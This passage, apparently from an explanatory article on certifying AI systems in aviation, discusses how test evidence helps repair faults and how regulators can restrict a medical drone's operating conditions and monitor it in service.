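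The two kinds of evidence also help developers repair a system. Bluebird's assessors could report that Hawk had failed to ensure separation, but they could not tell from its instructions alone which part of its logic was at fault. In the study by Procter and colleagues, the display of relevant aircraft helped controllers find one such fault. A developer can then change the rule in a rule-based agent, but may have to retrain a learned policy. Retraining can alter behaviour that has already passed the examination, so the regulator would need to see the tests repeated.

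A regulator who can't get a readable rule or enough tests can still restrict where the system flies. The medical drone might begin with routes well away from the airport, then cross the approach path only when no aircraft is due, and encounter landing aircraft only after it has handled enough abandoned landings in simulation. EASA's proposals would support this by requiring organisations to define the conditions in which their system may operate and to monitor it in service. If the record of a real flight shows that the software did something unexpected, engineers can add that situation to the tests for the next version.
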